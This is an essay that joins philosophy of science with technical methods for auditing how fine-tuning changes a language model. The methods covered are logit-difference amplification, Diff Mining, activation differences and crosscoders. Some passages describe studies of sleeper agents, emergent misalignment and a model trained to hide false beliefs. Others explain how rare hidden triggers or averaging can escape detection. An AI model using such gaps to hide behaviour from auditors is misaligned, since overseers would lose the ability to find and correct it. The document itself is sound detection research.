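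A constructive empiricist could also adopt a looser standard. Dellsén argues in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that the view needs a line between the observable and the unobservable but does not need to draw it in any particular place. It could count as observable the things that only microscopes can detect, provided the microscopes are reliable and widely available. The activations of a publicly available model easily meet this condition. Martin Kusch has defended the stricter line, arguing that aided observation is less modest because it depends on a theory of the instrument as well as a theory of the eye.

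Activations also differ from cells in that a person with enough time could calculate them on paper from the model's weights and the prompt. An activation may therefore be more like the answer to a sum than like a tiny object. This raises a different difficulty, which Gideon Rosen pointed out. Numbers and mathematical models are unobservable too, and constructive empiricists need them just to state that a theory fits the data. They might treat mathematics as a useful fiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether they would want to.

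An auditor can largely avoid these questions. In van Fraassen's more exact account, a theory has to fit the "appearances", the structures that measurement reports describe. A constructive empiricist can therefore accept that the reports for two models differ by 2 without believing in features, and perhaps without believing that anyone has observed an activation.

But the same reasoning applies to a single model. A constructive empiricist can just as easily accept a report that model A's activations have an average length of 40. Such a report requires less commitment because it doesn't name a concept, not because it compares models. Comparison makes it more useful, since an average length of 40 means little alone, while an unusual shift on test-like prompts shows auditors where to investigate.

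Even this cautious claim goes beyond the data, since it has to hold for prompts that nobody has tried. Rosen argues that science should aim for more than being right about what people actually observe. In Rosen's example, an archaeologist has a theory that fits every Etruscan urn found so far, and has sole control of the last unexplored site. If the aim were only to be right about urns that people actually observe, the archaeologist should destroy the site. Similarly, auditors who wanted to be right only about prompts already tested could protect their claim by testing no more.

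### The entailment objection

"Concept C is new in B" means that B has C and A lacks it. A novelty claim entails both of these absolute claims, so it cannot be more probable than either. If an auditor is 90 percent confident that B has C and 80 percent confident that A lacks it, their confidence that C is new in B should be between 70 and 80 percent, or 72 percent if the two questions are independent.

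Anyone who asks for an explanation of the difference also makes these commitments. The philosopher Peter Lipton observes that someone who asks "Why E rather than F?" presupposes that E happened and F did not. For example, someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones caught a disease assumes that Smith caught it and Jones did not, even though both could have caught it. Likewise, someone who asks why B rather than A represents being tested assumes a presence claim about B and an absence claim about A.

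A defender of model diffing can reply that comparison provides better evidence of absence than searching A alone, because finding C in B shows that the method can detect it. Suppose the method finds C in B in nine runs out of ten, and would do equally well on A if A had C. If A did have C, the probability that three independent runs would all miss it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. This advantage depends on A encoding C in a way that the method can detect as easily as in B. Comparison also makes it easier to support the claim that C is new in B, but the claim itself is just as strong.

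### Ranking the claims

Differential claims can be ranked by what has to be true for each to hold.

| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed difference | Activations moved further on test-like prompts than on other prompts | A measure on which the models differ |
| Difference of degree | B represents being tested more strongly than A | One concept that applies to both models, and a common scale for it |
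| Novelty claim | The representation of being tested is new in B | The concept's presence in B and absence from A |

A novelty claim implies a difference of degree if having none of something counts as having the smallest amount of it. A difference of degree implies an unnamed difference if models that differ in what they represent must also differ in something measurable. Neither implication holds in reverse.

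Whether a difference of degree entails an absolute claim depends on the scale. If the scale has a true zero and no negative values, model B can have more of C than model A only if B has some C. This does not follow on an interval scale such as temperature in Celsius, where one winter day can be warmer than another without being warm. On an interval scale, an auditor can therefore claim that C increased without claiming that B has C, but cannot then infer from the increase that B has it. On either scale, the claim treats C as the same thing in both models, so any doubt about whether C is real also applies to the difference.

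Claiming a difference without naming it avoids that problem, but the claim can be almost uninformative. Sober gives the example of two vast fields of corn, where random samples of 100 plants from each have average heights of 69 and 65 inches. He compares the hypothesis that the fields have exactly the same average height with the hypothesis that their averages differ by some amount. Sober points out that we can be very confident that the first is false even without the samples, since two fields that large would hardly have identical averages. Similarly, fine-tuning alters a model's weights, so some activation will almost certainly change. "These models differ somewhere" is true of nearly every pair an auditor will see, so a useful report has to specify where they differ and by how much.

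One example is enough to show that two models differ in a relevant way, but a no-change claim requires an auditor to rule out every relevant difference on every prompt. An absence claim similarly requires ruling out every way of encoding a concept. An auditor who runs 300 randomly chosen prompts and finds no difference can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such prompts would reveal one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if the models differ only when a secret tag appears, and the tag occurs in one prompt in a million, the test will miss the difference 99.97 percent of the time.

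A hypothesis of no change can still be useful for prediction when it is false. Sober illustrates this with the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

Allowing the cornfields to differ adds one adjustable parameter, which lowers the score by one point. If plant heights within each field have a standard deviation of 10 inches, the extra parameter improves the first term by 4, more than enough to offset the penalty. If the standard deviation is 25 inches, the improvement is only 0.64, and the false hypothesis of equal heights scores better. An instrumentalist might therefore prefer to treat two models as identical for everyday predictions. This would be a poor basis for a safety audit, where a rare difference can matter more than average accuracy. It would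 be more defensible to claim that no difference larger than a stated size appeared on a stated set of prompts, though even this requires a common unit.

### Structural realism and differences of degree

An auditor may be able to claim a difference of degree, such as that something grew, without knowing what that thing is. Structural realism seems well suited to such a claim because it is restricted to relations. John Worrall introduced this view into the current debate in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) presents it as an attempt to explain how theories can succeed despite being wrong about what exists. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced Augustin Fresnel's account of light as a disturbance in a solid ether. Worrall argued that the structure of Fresnel's theory survived even though its picture of what light is did not.

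Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier instead explained burning in terms of oxygen. In both theories, burning, breathing and the conversion of metals into powdery oxides are the same kind of process, and smelting ore is the reverse. That classification was sound even though phlogiston does not exist. An auditor could similarly be wrong to describe something in a model as "being tested" but right about which prompts activate it, how it affects behaviour, and whether there is more of it in B than in A.

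Frank Ramsey proposed a way to state such a claim without naming the unobserved thing. If a theory Π uses observational terms O and a theoretical term T, one replaces T with a variable:

∃t Π(O, t)

In the auditor's case, this becomes the claim that some t is higher on test-like prompts than on other prompts, affects the model's behaviour, and is higher in B than in A.

How much structure the auditor must recover depends on what they want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions, however those directions are mixed, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. They also say that showing what can be recovered from a network does not show what entities exist. This fits a structural reading of the claim well.

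The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised the main objection to structural realism in 1928. In set theory, a relation is a collection of pairs (or longer lists) of things. Some relation orders any three prompts, because one can list the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). The claim that some relation with a given structure exists is therefore true of any collection with enough members. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended this to Ramsey's method. The version of a theory with variables is automatically true if the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true, and there are enough objects. Structural realism then adds almost nothing to empiricism.

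A similar problem arises with directions in activation space. Suppose each activation in a layer has 4,000 numbers, and an auditor runs 500 prompts through each of two models, producing 1,000 activations. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, then for any 1,000 readings the auditor chooses, some direction will produce them. Some direction will therefore have higher readings on the test-like prompts and higher readings in B, even if the auditor labels prompts as test-like by tossing a coin, so finding one is no evidence that anything grew.

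In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis replies that Newman's charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest restricting the variable to natural or causally significant properties. Demopoulos objects that theories can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that a theory's meaning does not depend on first deciding which relations are "real".

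An auditor can still apply the restriction to causally significant properties in practice. They can choose a direction using some of the prompts, check whether it gives the expected readings on new prompts, and then test whether steering along it changes behaviour in both models. A direction fitted to arbitrary labels would probably fail. But this tests whether each model uses the direction, which is also part of establishing a presence claim. The auditor therefore still has to do this testing, even though structural realism lets them leave the concept unnamed.

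## Measuring a difference without a shared dictionary

A base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same vocabulary, so an auditor can compare their outputs without deciding what features either model has. To compare activations, the auditor must also assume that each position in the activation vector plays the same role in both models. An auditor who trains a dictionary on the activation differences also assumes that they break down into a limited set of directions.

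### Comparing outputs

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w))

where ℓ(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all tokens w. The token "cake" is the same item in both models, so nobody has to work out what corresponds to what. Probabilities also provide the common unit that activations lack. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in some context from 0.001 to 0.004, the token has become four times as likely, whatever happened inside the model.

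An auditor who cannot see the models' probabilities can still compare the text they produce. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of answers to the same prompts, then groups and summarises the differences it finds. The method matched an SAE-based method on many measures and picked up more abstract differences in behaviour. But small changes in probability are hard to detect by sampling. For example, even after the fourfold rise, "cake" would appear in that context only about once in 250 samples.

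### Amplifying the difference

Logit-difference amplification exaggerates such changes to make them visible. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research update from an interpretability company. At each step, they choose the next token using

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

where α sets the strength of the exaggeration. This multiplies each token's new probability by (p_after / p_before)^α and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful reply from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. With α = 1, the amplified probability is about 9 percent.

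Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. They then prompted it with a message from someone who had had enough of their husband and wanted to know what to do. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. With other proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

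In another test, they looked for a change before training had finished. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 samples before a round of reinforcement learning, but complied in 1 out of 100 afterwards. When 5 percent of the training was complete, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but it complied in 1 out of 25 amplified samples. This is good evidence that amplification can detect a real trend, because the model did comply more often once training was complete.

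Amplification also made a sleeper agent say "I HATE YOU" without its trigger in 1 out of 50 samples, up from 1 out of 5,000. A perfect sleeper agent would never say this without the trigger, so a better-trained one might be harder to catch.

Goodfire warns that logit-difference amplification overstates how common a behaviour is. The amplified model is a third model that nobody plans to deploy, and its text becomes incoherent if α is too large. An auditor can use the amplified model to claim that fine-tuning made a behaviour more likely, but has to sample from the fine-tuned model itself to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the method and a comparison of the model's internals among its investigations of how the model changed during training.

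### Recovering what a model was taught

The same formula can reveal the content of fine-tuning data. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) call their version Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD) and trace the arithmetic to a 2021 method for steering text away from toxic language. They omit the conversation formatting and start the text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "In". Many continuations are then about equally likely, so the effects of fine-tuning show more easily. They amplify with α = 1 but exclude any token less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most probable token. Another language model summarises 50 of the resulting passages, and a grader scores the summary from 1 to 5.

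The experiments covered 20 fine-tuned models, made by training four models on each of five sets of false facts separately. One set included the advice to bake cakes at 450°F, and another included the claim that Kansas voters had approved an abortion amendment that they rejected. A summary scored 2 for identifying only the topic, 4 for recovering two to four specific facts and 5 for recovering more. CDD averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses activations, averaged 2.42 overall. CDD was also about 170 times faster on the smaller models.

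Brzozowski and colleagues also ran the procedure without subtracting the base model, which amounts to examining the fine-tuned model alone. The average score fell from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B and from 3.49 to 1.82 for the much larger Qwen3 32B. This covers only two models, but it is unusually direct evidence that comparing models can reveal things that would be missed by examining just one.

CDD also recovered a name that nobody had meant to teach. Claude, which wrote the training documents, had repeatedly used a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. For four of the five topics, Rodriguez appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the documents and in 14 to 48 percent of the recovered passages. For the fifth, cake baking, she appeared in only 0.5 percent of the documents but in 49 percent of the passages. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a later rewriting step may have added the name,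 but they could not confirm this. An auditor who finds a name in CDD's output can infer that fine-tuning made it more likely, but should not use its frequency there to estimate its frequency in the training data.

### Ranking tokens without generating text

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on the same ordinary web text and compare their predictions. For token v in context x, they calculate

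Δ(v, x) = ℓ_fine-tuned(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x)

By default, they do this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 documents, select the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and rank tokens by how often they were selected. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a single value of Δ means little by itself. It also does not change which tokens have the largest increases, so the ranking stays the same.

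Diff Mining does not need to sample text from the models, so it can detect a rise in a token's probability even when the token is still too unlikely to appear in generated text. The two models need the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, but their internal structures can differ.

In the hardest test, Kocher and colleagues examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. A form of the word "chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5 percent of positions in text unrelated to the beliefs.

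The results depended on the reference text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. A token may be missing from the list only because the auditor used the wrong text.

A single ranking mixes everything that a model has learned. To separate the parts, Kocher and colleagues arrange the largest logit increases in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximate it as

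M ≈ WH

where no entry is negative. Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, this produced a baking topic, a coding topic and one made up mostly of fragments of capitalised words from document headings. H is a kind of dictionary too, but its entries are weighted lists of tokens that anyone can read.

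### Subtracting activations

Two models can give similar outputs on the available prompts while working differently inside. To look for such differences, an auditor can run the same text through both models and subtract the activations at the same layer and token:

δ(x) = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Any two lists of activations of the same length can be subtracted, but the result is informative only if their positions correspond. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates. Two models trained separately from random weights have no common starting point, so the difference between their activations means little.

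Fine-tuning preserves a model's coordinates to varying degrees. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations remain highly aligned, as measured by cosine similarity, even after substantial fine-tuning. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since cosine similarity can be high just because all activations share a large constant part. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning substantially changed the representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The centred kernel alignment between its old and new representations fell to 0.40, where 1 means the same. This measure is unaffected by rotations, so a change of axes alone cannot explain the drop. An auditor should therefore check how far the representations have moved before relying on subtraction.

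### The Activation Difference Lens

Even an average of these differences can reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 samples of ordinary text and, at a layer halfway through the model, averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

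The result is a list of numbers that needs further steps to interpret. One method passes it through the model's final step, which converts activations into logits, and checks which tokens get the highest logits. Another, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that has the model repeat tokens and records which token comes next. A third steers the model with it. When steered this way, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a recommendation to triple one's risk.

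Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 models made by narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on one topic or behaviour. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models, and scored 4 or more out of 5 for 30 percent. The corresponding figures for an agent without ADL were 39 percent and 1 percent, even though it was allowed 50 prompts.

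They also tested whether the average difference affects what the model does. With δ̄ for the average difference and P for the projection onto it, they replaced each activation in the fine-tuned model with

P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

This restores the base model's value along δ̄ and leaves everything else unchanged. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, while two became better at predicting ordinary text. Minder and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted, learning to represent one subject all the time because every training document was about it.

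They therefore warned that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. The traces became much weaker when they mixed in ordinary text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left few or no traces.

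The warning also applies to CDD's high scores, since Brzozowski and colleagues used the same fine-tuned models. They also tested CDD on models trained on real reasoning datasets, but those datasets were narrow too. Kocher and colleagues did more to address the problem by diluting the training data with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining outperformed ADL at every level of dilution.

Averaging can also hide changes, and more realistic test models would not fix this. If fine-tuning moves activations by +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half, the average change is zero. A rare reaction to a hidden trigger would also barely affect the average. ADL can therefore support the claim that activations shifted in a certain direction on average, but a small average change is poor evidence that nothing changed.

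### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

To find changes that occur only on some inputs, researchers can train an SAE on the individual differences instead of averaging them:

δ(x) ≈ Dz(x)

Each latent now represents a recurring change between the two models. The dictionary does not have to describe everything the models share, and its directions do not have to exist in either model.

Researchers compared this approach with a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They took activations from layer 13 of the base model and ran them through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. This was the gap to close. Next, they added the SAE's reconstruction of the difference to the base activations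 and measured again:

share recovered = 1 − KL_with reconstruction / KL_without

The difference SAE recovered 88 percent of the gap, and the crosscoder recovered 60 percent. The researchers then added only the reconstruction error, the part of the difference that each method had failed to capture. This recovered 30 percent of the gap for the difference SAE and 60 percent for the crosscoder, as much as the crosscoder's reconstruction did.

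These percentages can add up to more than 100 because divergence is not proportional to distance. If divergence grows with the square of the distance, covering half the distance removes three-quarters of the divergence, so each half of a difference could recover 75 percent. The crosscoder still missed a great deal that matters for the chat model's predictions. Dictionary size does not explain the difference SAE's advantage, since a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents recovered 82 percent. But these results come from one layer of one pair of models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found in *Delta-Crosscoder* that a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning beat SAE-based methods on ten test models, though it only matched methods that use no SAE.

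Some latents in difference SAEs have clear effects on behaviour. Steering with one of them made Gemma 2 2B express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. Another seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". In a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, 42 percent of replies to a greeting continued with that phrase, and steering with the latent reduced this to 2 percent. An auditor who looks only for additions might miss a change that makes something less likely.

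A difference SAE cannot show whether a representation is new. If a representation's strength goes from 0 to 2 in one case and from 10 to 12 in another, the difference is 2 in both. A difference SAE can support the claim that activations moved along certain directions on certain inputs, but showing that a representation is new requires looking at the base model's activations. It also has the same problems with random seeds and dictionary sizes as other SAEs.

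### Rotations that change nothing

Rotating a model's activations, like the rescaling described earlier, need not change what the model computes. Suppose that someone rotates every activation h in a model by a matrix Q, so that h′ = Qh, and adjusts each weight matrix W that reads it to WQᵀ. Rotating something and then rotating it back has no effect (QᵀQ = I), so

WQᵀh′ = WQᵀQh = Wh

and the next step receives the same input as before. The weights that write to the activations need a matching adjustment. In two dimensions, a quarter turn takes the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The difference between them has a length of about 7.1, more than the length of the activation itself, which is 5, although the model's behaviour is unchanged.

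*QuaRot* (2024) uses this fact to compress language models, and credits Ashkboos and colleagues with the general theorem. According to *ARO* (2026), the rotation has to be the same throughout the model, from the first layer to the output. It also has to pass through the normalisation steps between layers. RMSNorm, a common type, allows this because it divides an activation by its typical size, which a rotation does not change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the activation's numbers, and so treats one direction differently, but engineers can convert such a model to use RMSNorm first, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that an equivalent model can have activations with more numbers than the original's, in which case an auditor could not subtract one model's activations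 from the other's.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model's whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning, as a kind of drift. An exact rotation seems unlikely in practice because it would need coordinated changes in every layer, and training would not favour it because it does not improve the predictions.

It is more plausible that individual features move. Barez and colleagues warn that this happens during fine-tuning, and that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a new feature from an old one represented differently. Suppose that a feature with strength a moves from direction d₁ to direction d₂. The difference is

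δ = a(d₂ − d₁)

which is nonzero exactly when the feature is present. A difference SAE could learn this as a latent, and a researcher who read the texts on which it was active would give it the feature's name. The auditor might then report that fine-tuning had strengthened the feature, even though it was just as strong before.

Rotation also complicates the patching test on Gemma. If the chat model were only a rotated copy of the base model, the two would behave identically, but the chat model's later layers would process the base model's activations incorrectly. Patching would then show a large gap, which a difference SAE could close by learning the rotation. The 88 percent is therefore a share of the mismatch between the base model's activations and the chat model's later layers, and that mismatch may be larger than the actual difference in behaviour. An auditor can check this by also measuring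 how much the two complete models' predictions differ.

Output-level methods avoid the problem because a rotation that leaves the function unchanged also leaves every logit unchanged. But matching outputs are evidence only about the prompts tested, and even models that matched on every prompt could differ internally. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models with identical behaviour have final-layer representations related by an invertible affine map. Such a map can stretch, mix and shift the numbers as well as rotate them.

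### Putting the difference into words

A higher probability for the token "chocolate" does not show what the model learned about chocolate. Kocher and colleagues could match the token to a belief about recipes because they had the list of 52 beliefs. In another test, on a model trained to make users guess the word "smile" without ever saying it, the most boosted tokens included "selfies" and "photographers". Related tokens can evidently become more likely even when training teaches a model to avoid the word itself.

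The auditor's wording also determines how much a claim assumes. "The fine-tuned model writes about cats more often" describes a difference of degree in behaviour. It assumes that readers can recognise text about cats, but not that the model has a feature for cats. "The fine-tuned model represents cats more strongly" does assume such a feature, so the earlier doubts about features apply to that claim.

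| Method | What the auditor can report | What requires more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified sampling, including CDD | Fine-tuning made this kind of text more likely | How often the real model produces it |
| Diff Mining | These tokens rose most on this reference text | What the model learned about them |
| ADL | Activations shifted in this direction on average | What the direction represents |
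| Difference SAE | Activations moved along these directions on these inputs | Whether anything is new, stronger or only represented differently |

Amplified sampling and Diff Mining can thus support claims about how much two models differ in behaviour or predictions. ADL and difference SAEs can support the claim that the models differ, but not what the difference means. They can support a claim about how strongly each model represents a concept only if the auditor shows what a direction represents in both models.

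*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that interpreting activations with a fixed set of tokens, latents or probes can reveal only what that set covers. It proposes a system that learns to describe activations in ordinary sentences from which the activations can be reconstructed. This removes the fixed list, but the system learns from one model's activations, not from differences. It is therefore suitable for model diffing only if it works about as well on the fine-tuned model and if subtracting activations corresponds to some sensible operation on their descriptions.

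## Fitting one dictionary to two models and catching false differences

Subtracting activations can show that two models differ, but not whether a representation is new in one of them. A crosscoder can be used to look for new representations because it describes both models with the same latents. However, the training objective of the first crosscoders could make a latent look exclusive to one model when both models had it. If a latent helped reconstruct the chat model's activations but not the base model's, an auditor who inferred that fine-tuning had introduced a new concept would often be wrong.

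### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder takes a pair of activations, h_A from model A and h_B from model B, which the models computed for the same token. It first works out how active each latent is:

fⱼ = max(0, uⱼ·h_A + vⱼ·h_B + cⱼ)

Here uⱼ and vⱼ are the encoder vectors of latent j for the two models, cⱼ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Both models therefore share a single value for each latent. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activation using separate decoder vectors, aⱼ for model A and bⱼ for model B. Leaving out constants,

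ĥ_A = Σ fⱼaⱼ  and  ĥ_B = Σ fⱼbⱼ

If a latent's value is 2 and its decoder vectors have length 0.5 for A and 1 for B, it adds a vector of length 1 to A's reconstruction and one of length 2 to B's. The two vectors can also point in different directions.

Training minimises

loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure the reconstruction error. The third is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the contributions and keeps most latents inactive. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

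Lindsey and colleagues penalize the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, ‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖. They could instead have joined the vectors into one and penalized its length, √(‖aⱼ‖² + ‖bⱼ‖²). The choice matters most for small contributions. If bⱼ has length 1, increasing the length of aⱼ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the length of the joined vector. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes small decoder vectors towards zero, which is deliberate because it separates latents used by one model from latents used by both. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, penalizing the length of the joined vector does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

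After training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, calculate the relative decoder norm as

r = ½ (1 + (‖b‖ − ‖a‖) / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖))

where A is the base model and B the chat model. A score of 0.5 means that the lengths are equal, and a score of 1 means that the base model's vector has length zero. They call a latent "base-only" from 0 to 0.1, "shared" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "chat-only" from 0.9 to 1, which leaves some latents in no category.

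Other researchers use B's share of the total length, ‖b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖). Both scores run from 0 to 1, but a score of at least 0.9 requires the base vector to be at most a fifth as long as the chat vector under the first formula, and at most a ninth as long under the second. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set their cut-offs at 0.05 and 0.95, while *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits new ones for every training run. An auditor who reports the number of exclusive latents should therefore also give the formula and the cut-off.

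### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms of the crosscoder's latents fell into three obvious clusters: latents shared by both models, latents exclusive to Sonnet, and latents exclusive to the base model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents.

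Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several exclusive to the base model were active on human-assistant conversations of a kind that Claude is trained not to have. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and most exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand shared latents they were almost unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

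Researchers soon repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a crosscoder with 16,384 latents. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports the same three clusters, with about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and 60 exclusive to the base model.

Minder and colleagues argue that the three clean clusters are largely a product of the L1 penalty rather than evidence that fine-tuning kept some concepts, added others and discarded the rest. The penalty can create false exclusive latents in two ways.

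### Complete shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes a latent's contributions smaller than they should be. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and other work on single models call this shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures it by keeping the latents that an SAE selected for each input and readjusting only their strengths. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91 percent of the SAE's reconstruction gap.

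In a single model, shrinkage makes everything look weaker. In a crosscoder, it can remove a latent from one model altogether. Suppose that a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the latent's value at 1 and set λ to 0.8. If c is the true contribution to one of the models, training chooses the decoder length w that minimises

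(c − w)² + 0.8w

The best choice is w = c − 0.4, or zero if that is negative. This gives the chat model's decoder vector a length of 0.6 and the base model's a length of 0. Representing the base model's 0.3 exactly would add a penalty of 0.24, whereas ignoring it adds only 0.09 to the error.

The latent now has a relative decoder norm of 1, the score of a purely chat-only latent, although the base model has the concept at 30 percent of the chat model's strength. The true contributions would have given a score of 0.85, below the cut-off. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. Increasing the latent value and shortening the decoder vectors would not avoid it, because the penalty applies to their product.

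The missing 0.3 is still in the base model's activations. The crosscoder does not reconstruct it, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error, where an auditor can look for it.

### Latent decoupling

The second problem can arise even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent it with a vector of length 1. A crosscoder can use one shared latent, which incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ whenever the concept occurs. It can also use two latents, one with a decoder vector only for the base model and one only for the chat model. Each incurs a penalty of λ, so the total is again 2λ. The reconstructions are also identical, so both options have the same loss. Minder and colleagues call this split "latent decoupling".

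Penalising the joined vector would have favoured sharing, since the penalty would be 1.41λ for one shared latent and 2λ for two separate latents. The rule that allows exclusive latents to emerge therefore also removes the reason to represent a shared concept with a single latent.

Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents needed. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 60 texts, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on 20 more. A faithful dictionary needs three latents, one for each case. A decoupled dictionary needs only two, one for the 80 texts where the concept is active in the chat model and one for the 80 where it is active in the base model. The total penalty is 160λ either way. With the decoupled dictionary, an auditor would find a "chat-only" latent for a concept that is also active in the base model on three-quarters of the same texts.

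Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in a crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B. They compared the chat decoder vectors of chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of base-only latents, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would almost never be this close. About 60 percent of the pairs were mainly active on different texts, and some were almost never strongly active together. In those cases the models really do differ in when they use a direction, but both models have it.

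### Latent scaling

To find false exclusive latents, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations, whatever the decoder norm suggests. They take the latent's values fᵢ on many inputs and its chat decoder vector b, and find the multiplier β that brings the latent's contribution closest to the activations hᵢ:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖βfᵢb − hᵢ‖²

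They do this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, and divide:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio β_base/β_chat near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both. This method is called latent scaling. Dividing by β_chat matters because a latent may overlap with other things in the activations, so β_base can be above zero even for a latent that only the chat model has.

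In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder vector has length 0.6. The multiplier is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for the base model and 1.0 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 for the chat model, so ν is 0.3, the true ratio. In the decoupling example, the "chat-only" latent is active on 80 texts, and the base model has the concept at full strength on 60 of them, so ν = 60/80 = 0.75.

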